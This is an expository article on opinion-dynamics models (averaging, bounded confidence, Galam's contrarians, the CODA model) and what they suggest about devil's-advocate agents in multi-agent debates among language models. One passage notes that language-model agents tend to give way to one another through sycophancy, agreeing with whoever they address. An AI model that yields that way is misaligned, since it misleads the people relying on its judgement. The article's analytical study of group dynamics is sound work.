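# Dissenting agents and drift toward extreme answers in groups of language models

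## Opinion models, deliberating agents and kinds of drift

Opinion dynamics is the study of how the opinions in a group change as its members influence one another. Social scientists, mathematicians and physicists have built simple mathematical models of this process since the 1950s. Some of these models contain contrarians, agents that always oppose the opinion of those around them, and in some of those, including a share of contrarians makes extreme opinions weaker. More recently, engineers have begun to set up groups of language models that discuss a question before the group answers it. Such a group may include a devil's advocate, a member assigned to argue against the leading answer whatever its own answer would be. A devil's advocate could weaken extreme opinions in the way contrarians do only if groups of language models drift toward extremes in the first place and dissent acts on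 whatever causes the drift.

In a hypothetical group, five language-model agents rate a proposed policy from 0 (reject it) to 10 (adopt it at once), with 5 as the neutral point. Alone, they give 6, 6, 7, 7 and 8. After reading one another's reasons and revising, all five give 9, which is higher than any initial rating. Merely averaging their ratings could not have produced this result, because the average would have stayed between 6 and 8. Whether a sixth agent, told to disagree, would have helped depends on what moved the group from about 7 to 9. It also depends on what counts as help, since 9 may be the right rating.

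"Told to disagree" is also vague. A contrarian would argue for a low rating while the group stood at 9 and for a high one if the group fell to 2. A stubborn agent never changes its position. It might stay at 3 throughout, and it dissents only while the group is elsewhere. A devil's advocate opposes the leading answer because its instructions require it. A sincere dissenter reached 3 by itself and so has its own reasons to offer.

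### Averaging and bounded confidence

*Opinion dynamics* (Sîrbu, Loreto and colleagues, 2016) describes the usual model as a finite number of connected agents, a variable for each agent's opinion, and rules for how opinions change when agents interact. An opinion may be a yes or no, or a number on a scale. The modeller applies the rules repeatedly and looks at what opinions the population ends up with. This can show that a rule is enough to produce a pattern, but not that people follow the rule, and Sîrbu and colleagues found that tests against real data were still largely lacking.

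The oldest rule for numerical opinions is averaging, which most researchers know in the form that the statistician Morris DeGroot gave it in 1974. Agent i gives agent j a fixed weight A_ij, and the weights that any one agent hands out, including the weight on itself, add up to 1. At each step every agent moves to the weighted average of the opinions it sees:

x_i(t+1) = Σ_j A_ij x_j(t)

An agent at 6 that keeps half its weight for itself and splits the rest equally between an agent at 7 and an agent at 8 moves to 0.5 × 6 + 0.25 × 7 + 0.25 × 8 = 6.75. Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2026) explain in *Opinion dynamics*, a review of the field, that the whole group ends at one value if every agent influences every other, directly or through other agents. The speed depends on λ₂, the second-largest eigenvalue of the table of weights. After t steps, the distance to the final value has shrunk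 at least as fast as a constant times |λ₂|^t, and λ₂ is close to 1 when the group consists of cliques that give each other little weight.

An average always lies between the lowest and highest numbers that go into it, so the range of opinions can never widen. The rule therefore cannot produce the five agents' move to 9. Pure averaging also implies, oddly, that a single member who never yields will pull the whole group to its own opinion instead of just moderating it. If a stubborn sixth agent stays at 2 and the others weigh all six opinions equally, the five move to (34 + 2)/6 = 6 after one step and 5.33 after two, and they keep converging toward 2.

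Bounded confidence changes this by limiting who listens to whom. An agent takes account only of opinions within a set distance of its own. Guillaume Deffuant, Gérard Weisbuch and their co-workers developed one version of the idea around 2000, with an eye to farmers who were deciding whether to adopt environmentally friendlier practices under European agricultural policy. As Weisbuch, Deffuant and colleagues, in *Interacting Agents and Continuous Opinions Dynamics*, set it out, two agents with opinions x and y meet at random at each step, and if their opinions are close enough each moves part of the way toward the other:

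x' = x + μ(y − x) if |x − y| < u, and otherwise x' = x

The partner follows the same rule with x and y exchanged. The bound u stands for openness or uncertainty, and μ, between 0 and 0.5, sets how far an agent moves. Suppose u is 3 and μ is 0.25 on the 0-to-10 scale, and an agent at 6 meets one at 8. The gap of 2 is inside the bound, so the lower agent moves to 6 + 0.25 × 2 = 6.5 and the higher one to 7.5, and their average stays at 7. If an agent at 2 meets one at 8, the gap of 6 is outside the bound and neither moves.

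When the rule is applied repeatedly to a large population that starts out evenly spread, opinions gather into clusters, which stop influencing each other once they are too far apart. Weisbuch (2015), in *From anti-conformism to extremism*, gives a rule of thumb for the number of clusters: the whole-number part of w/2u, where w is the width of the scale and u is the bound. On a scale from 0 to 10, a bound of 3 gives one cluster, a bound of 2 gives two and a bound of 1 gives five. This rule of thumb applies to big clusters in big populations. In *Persuasion dynamics*, a paper on the same model, the few stragglers outside the main clusters are not counted. The rule of thumb is therefore consistent with the stricter figure in the review by Starnini and colleagues, where complete consensus, with no stragglers, needs a bound of more than half the scale.

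A few unusual agents can change the result. Weisbuch and colleagues simulated 200 agents with opinions on a scale from 0 to 1, of which 192 had a bound of 0.2 and 8 had a bound of 0.4. The population formed two large clusters for a while, but the eight more open agents kept exchanging opinions with both, and the clusters eventually merged. These eight agents affected the result by considering a wider range of opinions, without any rule that made them disagree.

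Rainer Hegselmann and Ulrich Krause published the other standard version in 2002. All agents update at the same moment rather than in pairs, and each moves to the plain average of every opinion within the bound, including its own. Weisbuch considers this well suited to discussions in committees. With a bound of 3, the five agents at 6, 6, 7, 7 and 8 are all within reach of one another and arrive together at 6.8 in one step. A sixth agent at 2, which won over the group under DeGroot's rule, is out of reach here and has no effect on the others. Had it started at 5, it would have been within reach of everyone, and all six would have met at 6.5, only slightly below 6.8.

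### Rules that carry a group past its starting range

Neither version of bounded confidence can take a group beyond its most extreme member, because both still average. Starnini and colleagues classify the ways a message can move the agent that receives it. Under assimilation, which is a form of averaging, the agent moves toward the message. Two other kinds of influence can take a group beyond its most extreme member. Under distancing, the agent moves away from the message, and under directional updating, it moves further to the side of neutral that the message is on.

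Suppose an agent at 8 reads a message from an agent at 7. Assimilation pulls it down toward 7. Distancing pushes it up, away from 7. Directional updating also pushes it up, because 7 is on the favourable side of the midpoint. Someone who saw only the agent's move from 8 to 8.5 could not tell distancing from directional updating. A message from a dissenter at 2 separates them. Directional updating now brings the agent down, since 2 is on the unfavourable side, whereas distancing drives it further up. Two groups may thus show the same drift toward 10, and the same dissenter would moderate one and inflame the other. (Contrarians, too, can moderate a population or radicalise it, depending on the rule they follow.)

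Directional updating is the only one of the three that Starnini and colleagues connect with the effects of discussion in human groups. They link it to persuasive arguments theory, which explains changes of opinion by the arguments people hear. Suppose agent A knows two reasons for a policy and one against, and agent B knows the same objection but two different reasons in favour. Each has a balance of one reason in favour. After they talk, both know four reasons for and one against, a balance of three. They agreed from the start but still moved, because each gave the other new reasons for the side they already preferred. On this account, a dissenter that only states its position, such as "3", contributes nothing, while one that supplies two new objections brings the balance back down to one.

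### How a multi-agent debate runs

Engineers call the corresponding procedure for language models multi-agent debate. Each agent gets a prompt containing the question, the required form of the answer and perhaps a role, such as economist or devil's advocate. Each agent answers alone, usually with some lines of reasoning. A controlling program then collects the answers and pastes them into a new prompt for every agent, with a request to consider what the others wrote and answer again. This makes one round, which the program repeats a fixed number of times or until the answers agree. It then produces a single answer by majority vote, by averaging if the answers are numbers, or by giving the whole transcript to a separate model that acts as judge.

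Designs differ in what each agent sees and when. If all agents revise at once from the same transcript, the timing is that of the Hegselmann and Krause model. If they speak in turn, later speakers see what earlier ones said, so the order of speaking becomes an experimental variable. Some designs use a judge, which, unlike a vote, can choose one well-argued answer against four others.

Language-model agents also differ from the agents in an opinion model. In a DeGroot model, the modeller gives each agent a number as its opinion and a fixed weight for each neighbour. A language-model agent typically carries nothing from one round to the next except the text that the program includes in its prompt. Its opinion is whatever it writes when asked, and nobody sets the weight it gives to its peers, so researchers have to infer that weight from how its answers change. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026)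 point out in *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* that a behavioural rule in simulations with language models is a sentence the experimenter adds to each agent's profile. The model interprets that sentence, whereas an ordinary agent executes a fixed policy. An instruction to disagree is a rule of this sort, so researchers have to measure whether an agent that receives it behaves like a contrarian.

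The five agents may also be copies of one model. They then share a model prior, the answer the model tends to give when asked alone, and the difference between a 6 and an 8 may come only from the randomness in how the model picks its words. Asking five copies is more like asking one person five times than asking a committee of five. The copies may also give way to each other for reasons unrelated to the arguments, because language models tend to agree with whoever they are talking to, which is called sycophancy.

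### Four outcomes and how to measure them

People use "polarised", "extreme" and "in agreement" loosely for the results of a discussion, and four different outcomes hide behind these words.

Consensus means that all or nearly all members hold the same position, whether it is moderate or extreme, right or wrong. The natural measure is the spread of their ratings, such as the standard deviation, which is zero when everyone agrees.

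Political scientists use "polarisation" to mean a split into two camps far apart, which produces a large spread of opinions. Starnini and colleagues measure spread by multiplying the standard deviation by 2 and dividing by the width of the scale, which gives 0 for consensus and 1 for two equal camps at opposite ends. An even distribution of opinions scores about 0.58, which they suggest as a dividing line. Scores in the middle of the range are ambiguous, because opinions spread broadly across the scale can score the same as two moderately separated camps.

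Group polarisation is the finding from social psychology that discussion moves a group further in the direction it already leaned. Despite the name, the group need not split into camps and may end in perfect agreement. Researchers measure group polarisation by the shift in the group's mean position, counted as positive when it moves away from neutral on the side where the group started. A related measure is extremity, which is how far positions lie from the midpoint of the scale or, where agents state probabilities, how close those are to 0 or 1.

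A group can agree on a wrong answer only if the question has a right one. The measure is accuracy, which for numerical answers means the distance between the group's answer and the correct one.

The five agents from the beginning can illustrate all four. Suppose the rating was a prediction of how many of ten pilot towns the policy would work in, and the actual number turned out to be 7. The table compares the agents' starting point with four possible endings.

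| | Ratings | Spread (standard deviation) | Shift of the mean | Extremity (average distance from 5) | Error of the mean (truth is 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 6, 6, 7, 7, 8 | 0.75 | | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| Moderate consensus | 6.8 from all five | 0 | 0 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| Two camps | 2, 2, 10, 10, 10 | 3.92 | 0 | 4.2 | 0.2 |
| Group polarisation | 9 from all five | 0 | +2.2 | 4 | 2 |
| Neutral but wrong | 5 from all five | 0 | −1.8 | 0 | 2 |

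Recording only the spread of answers would show no difference between the three groups that agree, although one is nearly right and the other two are off by 2. The two camps would be missed if only the mean were recorded, because they average 6.8, exactly as the group did before it talked. The error of the mean is therefore unchanged, even though every member is now further from the truth than any was at the start. The final step of the procedure also matters, since a majority vote would turn the two camps into an answer of 10, which is off by 3.

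The last two rows are the most relevant to the devil's advocate. Suppose adding one moved the final rating from 9 to 5. Extremity would drop from 4 to 0, but the group's error would stay the same. If the truth were 9, the drift would have made the group more accurate, and the dissenter would have undone that gain. A study that finds less extreme answers therefore hasn't yet shown that they are more accurate, and a gain in accuracy isn't by itself evidence of any change in extremity.

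### Where group polarisation comes from

The social psychologists Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni introduced the idea of group polarisation in 1969. According to Simply Psychology's *Group Polarization in Psychology*, their participants were 140 male secondary-school students, who discussed Charles de Gaulle and the Americans. Each student first rated a set of statements alone. Small groups then discussed the statements until they agreed on a rating, and afterwards each student rated them alone again.

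*Group-Induced Extremization*, a 1973 review by Lamm, Trommsdorff and Rost-Schaude, reports the average ratings on a scale from −3 to +3. Opinion of de Gaulle was mildly favourable beforehand, at 0.90, and rose to 1.18 after discussion. Opinion of the Americans was mildly unfavourable, at −0.61, and fell to −1.09. Each average moved further from neutral on the side where it began. The effect persisted in the private ratings at the end, so it was more than politeness toward the group. The shifts were small, at 0.28 and 0.48 on a seven-point scale, and left both averages well short of the ends. In this literature, "more extreme" usually means somewhat further from neutral.

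Group polarisation can produce two-camp polarisation when like-minded people talk among themselves. Fulay and Roy (2025), in *The Empty Chair*, cite a "Deliberation Day" in Colorado at which liberal participants moved to the left on three political issues and conservative participants moved to the right. Each side showed group polarisation, and the gap between them widened. They also cite recent work in which like-minded groups became less polarised when their discussion was suitably structured, so the drift is not inevitable.

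Lamm and colleagues interpret the early experiments more skeptically, and their interpretation applies to any group with a dissenter. In their example, four people start at +5, +2, +1 and −2 on a scale from −5 to +5, for an average of 1.5. During the discussion the lone opponent partly gives in and moves to 0, while the others stay where they are. The group's average becomes more extreme, rising to 2.0, but only because one person conformed. The members' average distance from neutral falls from 2.5 to 2.0. Lamm and colleagues suspected that much of the evidence up to then was of this kind, because most studies measured only how extreme the group's average was.

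They could not explain all of it that way. David Myers and George Bishop ran one experiment using only topics on which the participants already leaned clearly to one side. Individual positions became more extreme too, and on average 76% of the arguments favoured the already dominant side. That fits the account in which people pick up new reasons for what they already think. Two other studies in the review, which did not select topics this way, found no such increase in individual extremity.

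The average alone is therefore misleading when a group of language models contains a dissenter. If a devil's advocate starts at 2 and then yields to the majority, the group's mean goes up, and the result looks like a drift toward the extreme that the dissenter failed to stop or even caused. Experimenters can avoid this mistake by tracking the other members separately. Several of the human studies also had participants give their ratings twice without any discussion in between, and found no shift. Debates among language models need this control at least as much, because a model asked to reconsider may change its answer without any input from other agents. A debate shows an effect of the group only to the extent that its agents move further than they would when reconsidering alone.

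## Contrarians in majority-rule models

*Contrarian Deterministic Effect* (2004), by the physicist Serge Galam, brought contrarians into opinion dynamics with a model that has two opinions, A and B. Galam took his earlier model, in which everyone follows the local majority, and added people who do the opposite.

Without contrarians, the model works as follows. People meet in random groups of three. Everyone in a group adopts the opinion that at least two of the three held on arrival. The groups then dissolve, and new random groups form for the next round. If a share p of the population holds A, a group contains three supporters of A with probability p³ and exactly two with probability 3p²(1 − p). Both kinds of group end up entirely on A's side, so the share after one round is

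p' = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If support for A starts at 0.45, it falls to 0.43, 0.39, 0.34, 0.26 and 0.17 over five rounds, and to nearly zero after three more. If it starts at 0.55, it rises to unanimity in the same way. An exact 50–50 split doesn't change, but any small lead grows by about half in each round, because the larger camp wins more than its share of the groups.

### Adding contrarians

Galam's contrarians take part in the discussion and the vote like everyone else. Once the group has agreed and they have left it, they switch to the opposite side, whichever side that is. Let a be their share of the population, and write f for the share that majority rule alone would put on A's side. A fraction a of those people leave for B, while a fraction a of the people on B's side come over to A. This gives

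p' = (1 − a)f + a(1 − f) = (1 − 2a)(p³ + 3p²(1 − p)) + a

Unanimity cannot last under this rule, since a population that all held A would lose a fraction a of its members to B in the next round. With 10% contrarians and a start of 0.45, support for A goes to 0.44, 0.43, 0.41, 0.40 and 0.38. It settles near 0.15 after 17 rounds, against 8 rounds to reach zero without contrarians. Starts above one half lead to 0.85. To find these resting points, set p' equal to p, which gives 50–50 and two others:

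p = ½ ± ½√((1 − 6a)/(1 − 2a))

For a = 0.10 the square root is about 0.71, hence the split of 85 to 15. As a rises the two resting points move toward each other, and at a = 1/6 they meet at one half. The reason is easier to see if d stands for A's lead over one half, so that p = ½ + d. The update then becomes

d' = (1 − 2a)(1.5d − 2d³)

When the lead is small, the d³ term hardly matters and each round multiplies the lead by 1.5(1 − 2a). The 1.5 comes from majority rule and the (1 − 2a) from contrarians. If a exceeds 1/6, the product is below 1 and the lead shrinks. With 20% contrarians, a majority of 90% falls to 78%, 73% and 69% in three rounds and keeps falling toward 50%. At 50%, about 35% of the agents still change sides in every round, but equally many go each way.

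### How the threshold depends on the set-up

The critical share is higher in larger groups. A group of nine reflects the overall majority more reliably than a group of three does, so majority rule amplifies small leads more strongly and it takes more contrarians to cancel the effect. For an odd group size k, the amplification near 50–50 is

s = (½)^(k−1) Σ (2i − k) C(k, i), with i running from (k + 1)/2 to k

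where C(k, i) is the number of ways to choose i members out of k. The critical share is then a = ½(1 − 1/s). For groups of five, s is (1 × 10 + 3 × 5 + 5 × 1)/16 = 1.875, and a comes to 7/30.

| Group size | Amplification of a small lead | Critical share of contrarians |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.50 | 1/6 (0.17) |
| 5 | 1.88 | 7/30 (0.23) |
| 7 | 2.19 | 0.27 |
| 9 | 2.46 | 0.30 |

The critical share approaches one half as groups grow. Galam's original paper gives it as 0.33 for groups of five, which does not follow from his own formula, and has a factor (2a − 1) that should be (1 − 2a). *From 2000 Bush-Gore to 2006 Italian elections* corrects the sign but repeats the 0.33.

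A more consequential assumption is that contrarians are chosen at random again in each round. *Contrarian Majority Dynamics* (Galam, 2026) states that permanent contrarians lead to the same equation, because a randomly picked agent is a contrarian with probability a in either case. This holds only in the first round. After that, permanent contrarians tend to be on the minority side, and their own votes count in the groups they then oppose. Suppose 20% of agents are permanent contrarians and 60% of each kind of agent start on A's side. After one round, A has 65% of the ordinary agents and 35% of the contrarians, or 59% overall. The equation predicts 58% after the second round, but tracking the two kinds separately gives 62%. The result is higher because a contrarian on B's side sometimes helps give its group a B majority, then opposes that majority by switching to A.

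The threshold also changes. Suppose opinion is near 50–50, with ordinary agents leaning toward A by u and contrarians by v. The overall lead is then d = (1 − a)u + av. After one round, the leans become u' = d + u/2 and v' = −(d + v/2). The lead stays constant only if u = 2d and v = −2d/3, which happens at a = 3/8. Permanent contrarians must therefore be more than twice as numerous as temporary ones to erase a majority. A devil's advocate who keeps the role for a whole discussion is a permanent contrarian.

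All these figures also depend on the assumption that groups form at random from a large population. *Topology-dependent criticality in triplet majority-rule dynamics with collective reversal on quenched networks* (2026) examines groups of three on fixed networks, where the critical point depends on who is connected to whom. The value of 1/6 therefore can't be used to decide how many dissenters to put in a debate among five agents who all keep talking to one another.

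In the equation for temporary contrarians, the term a can be written as 2a × ½, so the shares evolve exactly as they would if a fraction 2a of the agents ignored the discussion and tossed a coin. One sixth of the population acting as contrarians therefore has the same effect on the shares as one third answering at random. In *Contrarian Majority Dynamics*, Galam insists that contrarians differ from thermal noise, physicists' standard model of disorder. When three agents revise at once and a is 0.10, one cycle through three states of the group is 81 times as probable in one direction as in the other, whereas thermal noise at equilibrium would make both directions equally probable. This difference appears in the paths of individual groups but not in the overall shares. If a dissenting agent changes the outcome of an experiment, the experimenter would still need a comparison with an agent that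 answers at random to know whether opposition caused the change.

### A 50–50 split is not a moderate opinion

Agents in this model hold either A or B, and none of them can hold A more or less strongly. The share p only counts supporters, so a move from unanimity to 50–50 does not show that agents' views have become more moderate. If A and B stood for ratings of 10 and 0, every agent would be at an end of the scale with or without contrarians. On the measure of spread that Starnini and colleagues use, the contrarians would have moved the population from 0 (consensus) to 1 (the greatest possible polarisation). Testing whether contrarians make anyone's view less extreme requires a model with graded beliefs.

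A 50–50 split is more accurate than consensus only when the initial majority is wrong. Suppose A is the correct answer and 70% of agents hold it at the start. Without contrarians, everyone ends up correct, but with 20% contrarians only half do. If only 45% are correct at the start, the same share of contrarians raises the final share of correct agents from zero to one half. When the share of contrarians is below the threshold, a vote at the end picks the side that led at the start, as it would without contrarians. Above the threshold, a vote after enough rounds is decided by chance. Contrarians of this kind never systematically turn a wrong majority into a right one. They do help whichever side is behind, as Galam (2026) notes in *Ratio-Dependent Contrarian Activation in Opinion Dynamics*, because above the threshold a side that would have lost has an even chance of winning.

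Galam attributed a run of very close elections to the 50–50 state, including the American election of 2000 and the Italian election of 2006, where the margin was 24,755 votes out of more than 38 million. He cautions that "it is only a model", and these elections are weak support for it because he did not measure the share of contrarians in any of the electorates. He also attributed the clearer American result of 2004 to the release of a Bin Laden videotape just before the vote.

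### Other rules for following and opposing

The threshold exists because majority rule amplifies leads. In the voter model, an older model of opinion dynamics, each agent occasionally copies one randomly chosen other agent. This leaves the expected share of each opinion unchanged, although chance fluctuations eventually bring a finite population to consensus. Masuda (2013), in *Voter models with contrarian agents*, added three kinds of permanent contrarians: those that oppose ordinary agents, those that oppose other contrarians, and those that oppose everybody. With each kind, any positive share of contrarians in a large population makes 50–50 the stable average. There is no threshold because copying one random agent does not amplify leads.

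How closely the population stays around 50–50 depends on the number of contrarians. Among 10,000 agents, Masuda's formula for contrarians that oppose ordinary agents gives a standard deviation of 1.7 percentage points with 500 contrarians and 5 points with 50, and his simulations agree. With a single contrarian, the ordinary agents drift over the whole range, and over a long time every split is about equally likely. A lone contrarian thus prevents permanent consensus but leaves the group close to unanimity for part of the time. (If contrarians oppose only each other, a lone one has nobody to oppose and consensus returns.)

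Contrarians may also object to unanimity but not to a divided group. In *Ratio-Dependent Contrarian Activation*, Galam gives agents one probability of opposing a group of three that starts out unanimous and another of opposing one that starts out split 2–1. The population goes to 50–50 once the two probabilities add up to more than 1/3. If they are equal, the threshold for each is 1/6, as in the earlier model. If agents object only to unanimous groups, they must do so more than a third of the time to erase the majority. When they do so 20% of the time, a 79–21 majority survives.

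The outcome is less orderly when contrarians react to the state of the whole population, which they might know from opinion polls. Borghesi and Galam (2006), in *Chaotic, staggered and polarized dynamics in opinion forming*, let a fraction *a* of the current overall majority defect after each round, while nobody defects from the minority. With *a* = 0.20 and 60% for A at the start, support for A goes to 52%, 42%, 51% and 41%, and never settles. The swings are chaotic, meaning a tiny difference at the start soon leads to a different sequence of winners. Below *a* = 1/9, swings occur only when the initial split is close. With 5% defecting, a start between about 44% and 56% leads to small swings around one half, and a start outside that range leads to a stable split of about 94 to 6. Above roughly *a* = 0.301, the majority changes sides regularly instead of chaotically. Borghesi and Galam point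 out that a real campaign has too few rounds for chaotic behaviour to develop, and that they could not predict which type of outcome an election would have.

The 50–50 result also depends on contrarians being equally common on both sides. Galam and Cheon (2019), in *Asymmetric Contrarians in Opinion Dynamics*, gave supporters of A and B different probabilities of defecting after the group vote. At 8% for A and 10% for B, there are still two stable splits, but A needs only a little over 46% at the start to win. At 20% and 22%, A, the side with slightly fewer defectors, ends with 57% whatever its initial share. According to Galam's review *Sociophysics* (2008), having enough stubborn agents also leads to a single stable split, which favours the side with more of them.

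Groups of even size add another source of imbalance, because they can tie. Galam (2024), in *Democratic Thwarting of Majority Rule in opinion dynamics*, assumes that a shared prejudice settles ties, in favour of A with probability k. In groups of four with k = 0.8 and no contrarians, A wins if its initial share is above about 31% and loses if it is below. Adding 10% contrarians removes this tipping point, and A then ends with 89% whatever its initial share, even 5%. The share of contrarians needed to remove the tipping point falls from 16.7% when ties are equally likely to go either way to 5.5% when they always go the same way. When B starts with a majority, the contrarians shrink it, and the prejudice in tied groups then produces a large majority for A rather than an even split.

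## Contrarians where agreement makes opinions more extreme

Galam's agents hold A or B with nothing in between, so his contrarians can divide a population but cannot make anyone less sure. *Continuous Opinions and Discrete Actions in Opinion Dynamics Problems* (Martins, 2007) introduced the CODA model, in which a graded belief underlies each agent's yes-or-no choice. Agents who agree push one another toward certainty, so the model can be used to test whether contrarians counteract that effect.

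### How the CODA model works

Each agent assigns a probability p to A being the better option. It shows the others only its choice, which is A if p is above one half and B if p is below, so a neighbour cannot tell a belief of 51% from one of 99%.

Agents assume that other people choose the better option with a fixed probability α above one half, say 0.7. When an agent sees a neighbour choose A, it updates its belief using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. It multiplies its odds that A is better, p/(1 − p), by α/(1 − α), which is 0.7/0.3 or about 2.33. An agent that is 60% sure A is better has odds of 1.5 to 1, and seeing one neighbour choose A raises them to 3.5 to 1, or 78%.

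Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition. Let ν = ln(p/(1 − p)), the log-odds, which is 0 at 50%, positive when the agent prefers A and negative when it prefers B. The visible choice is the sign of ν, and the rule becomes

ν' = ν + a after seeing a choice of A, and ν' = ν − a after seeing a choice of B, with a = ln(α/(1 − α))

For α = 0.7 the step a is 0.847. (In Galam's equations a was the share of contrarians. Here it is the step, and c will be the share.)

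The step is the same size however sure the neighbour is and however often the agent has seen that neighbour before. Suppose two agents start with 60% belief in A and keep looking at each other. Their beliefs rise to 78%, 89%, 95% and 98% over four observations. Neither has learned anything new about A, but each counts the other's unchanged choice as new evidence every time, even though it has partly influenced that choice itself.

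Martins simulated 2,500 agents on a 50×50 grid, where each agent observed one of its four neighbours at a time. All beliefs started between 40% and 60%, so a single contrary observation could change any agent's choice. Regions of agreement soon formed. After an average of 800 updates per agent, many agents on both sides would have needed about 800 contrary observations to change their choice. Their remaining doubt depends heavily on α, which measures how much agents trust each other. It is 4 × 10⁻²⁹⁵ for α = 0.7, about 10⁻¹⁴ for α = 0.51 and nearly 4% for α = 0.501, but the number of contrary observations needed is about the same in each case.

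The population as a whole ended up in two camps because of group polarisation inside each region.

### A minority of opponents slows the growth

Suppose a share q of the choices that an agent sees go against its own. Each observation then changes its log-odds, in the direction it already leans, by an average of

(1 − q)a − qa = a(1 − 2q)

This is positive for any q below one half. With α = 0.7, an agent that starts at 60% reaches 99.99% after ten agreeing observations. If two of the ten oppose it, the agent gains a net six steps and reaches 99.6%. If four oppose it, the agent gains a net two and reaches 89%.

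The moderation in the last case is temporary. After 50 observations with the same 40% opposition, the agent has gained ten steps and is also at 99.99%. The opponents made it take five times as long. How much a dissenter moderates the others therefore depends on when the discussion ends, and a comparison after three rounds could show a large effect that would be gone after fifteen.

The borders between regions harden by the same arithmetic. On a straight border, an agent has three neighbours on its side and one on the other, so it moves an average of half a step away from neutral per observation. After 800 observations it is about 400 steps from neutral, give or take 25. At a corner, two neighbours agree with the agent and two disagree, so its average movement is zero and it may change sides repeatedly.

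### Martins and Kuba's simulations

Martins and Kuba (2009), in *The Importance of Disagreeing*, made some agents permanent contrarians, which move one step away from whatever choice they see. In Bayesian terms, a contrarian believes that other people are wrong more often than right, which makes α less than one half and the step negative. The grid had 32×32 agents with four neighbours each. Each agent was equally likely to start on either side, less than one step from switching.

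Without contrarians, the distribution of final beliefs had high peaks at both extremes. With 10% contrarians, the peak in the middle was already as high as those at the extremes. At 50%, the extremes were little more than thick tails, and the spread of opinions (the standard deviation of ν) had dropped to about half its highest value. A 64×64 grid gave almost the same curve. With more than 50% contrarians, the extreme peaks returned.

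The halving can be a much smaller change when beliefs are expressed as probabilities. Martins and Kuba measured beliefs in steps from neutral and did not fix the size of a step. If α is 0.7 and an agent goes from 800 steps to 400, the probability it gives to the other choice rises from about 10⁻²⁹⁴ to 10⁻¹⁴⁷, so it is still practically certain. With α = 0.501, the same change would take it from 96% to 83%. Contrarians clearly made agents less entrenched, in that fewer contrary observations would change their choice. Whether they also made agents less extreme, with probabilities further from 0 or 1, depends on α. Only agents within about a step of neutral, which for α = 0.7 means between 30% and 70%, are moderate on both measures.

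Contrarians can also become extremists. Martins and Kuba ran a second set of simulations in which 95% of agents started on A's side. The population reached consensus on A without contrarians, but adding them made consensus impossible, as in Galam's model, and a minority of extreme B supporters survived. A contrarian surrounded by four A supporters moves toward B at every observation, as fast as an ordinary agent in the same position moves toward A, and ends up just as certain as the agents it opposes. An ordinary agent next to one such contrarian sees three choices of A for every B and moves toward A at half speed, which produced a separate peak in the distribution of opinions, between the moderates and the extreme majority.

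The same happens in a small group. Suppose five ordinary agents who are 60% sure of A and one contrarian who is 40% sure of A all observe one another twice. Each ordinary agent has then seen eight choices of A and two of B, and is 99.6% sure of A. The contrarian has seen ten choices of A and is 99.99% sure of B. Ordinary agents who see only agreement become 99.99% sure of A, so the contrarian has barely moderated the others. The group looks much more moderate because its average belief in A is 83%, but that average is low mainly because it includes the contrarian's extreme belief in B.

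### How much the grid matters

Opinions become extreme again when contrarians make up more than 50% of the population, because contrarians can also reinforce one another. On a grid where each agent has four neighbours, they can settle into a chessboard pattern of alternating choices. Each contrarian then sees only choices opposite to its own and becomes surer with every observation. A population made up entirely of contrarians therefore becomes as extreme as one without any.

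When Martins and Kuba also counted diagonal neighbours, giving each agent eight, a population of contrarians formed stripes instead of a chessboard. Each agent then had six opposing neighbours and two agreeing ones. This still reinforces contrarians' opinions, but at half the speed. The return of extreme opinions above 50% contrarians is therefore partly a result of the grid.

The tall moderate peak at 10% probably also results from the grid, where some agents stay moderate because their few neighbours happen to be evenly divided. Martins and Kuba worked out what happens if every agent is subject to the same average influence, as in a large, well-mixed population. As long as contrarians are a minority, all ordinary agents end up on one side and all contrarians on the other, so the majority has a share of 1 − c. Because a share c of the population opposes them, ordinary agents' log-odds grow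 by a(1 − 2c) per observation. The contrarians' log-odds grow equally fast in the other direction. With 10% contrarians, both camps become more extreme at 80% of the maximum rate, a, and nobody remains in the middle. A debate in which all agents read all the others is more like the well-mixed case.

In the simulations, the majority shrank as contrarians became more common, but a tie appeared only when they made up about half the population. In Galam's groups of three, a tie appears when contrarians, chosen afresh each round, make up one sixth. The shares differ because beliefs in the simulations can become strong, and an agent that is hundreds of steps from neutral does not change sides after one lost vote. Martins and Kuba also made 30% of the agents stubborn while varying the share of contrarians as before, with half of the population starting on each side. Although stubborn agents follow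 no rule of opposition, they made the other agents somewhat less extreme than in the simulations without them, because they often ended up in regions where the agents around them disagreed.

### Adding beliefs and averaging them

One might suspect that CODA agents become extreme because they can't see how unsure their neighbours are. Martins (2008), in *A Bayesian Framework for Opinion Updates*, tested this by having agents state their probabilities. Under the rule he derived, an agent adds its neighbour's log-odds to its own:

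ν_i' = ν_i + ν_j

Two agents who do this, both starting at 60%, go to 69%, 84% and then 96% in three exchanges. On a grid, five interactions per agent produced opinions that would have taken about 100 interactions in the original model, and after 500 every run had reached full consensus. Being open about uncertainty made opinions more extreme. Martins concluded that the extremism came from the question, which offered two options and no compromise. If agents estimate a number instead, a similar Bayesian derivation gives something close to bounded confidence. A neighbour's estimate of 7 is evidence for 7, so an agent that already says 7 has no reason to move to 8.

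Yet a binary question does not by itself force agents to add. Chowdhury, Morărescu and colleagues (2016), in *Continuous opinions and discrete actions in social networks*, replaced the fixed step with a form of averaging. If a share r of an agent's neighbours choose A, its belief changes to

p' = p + p(1 − p)(r − p)

The belief moves toward r and stops there. Unanimous neighbours still lead an agent to certainty, but if 20% of its neighbours keep choosing B, its belief settles at 80%. Under the fixed step, the same opposition took an agent to 99.6% after ten observations, and its belief kept rising. A lasting minority of opponents therefore limits certainty in this version, while in the original it only delays it. When Chowdhury and colleagues let agents see each other's probabilities, everyone converged on a value within the starting range, the reverse of what Martins found.

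The important distinction is therefore between reinforcing influence, where agreement makes an agent's opinion more extreme, and averaging influence, where it doesn't. Starnini and colleagues tell them apart by considering what an agent does when it receives its own opinion as a message. Under directional updating, the class to which CODA belongs, the agent moves further in the direction it already leans, while under averaging it stays where it is.

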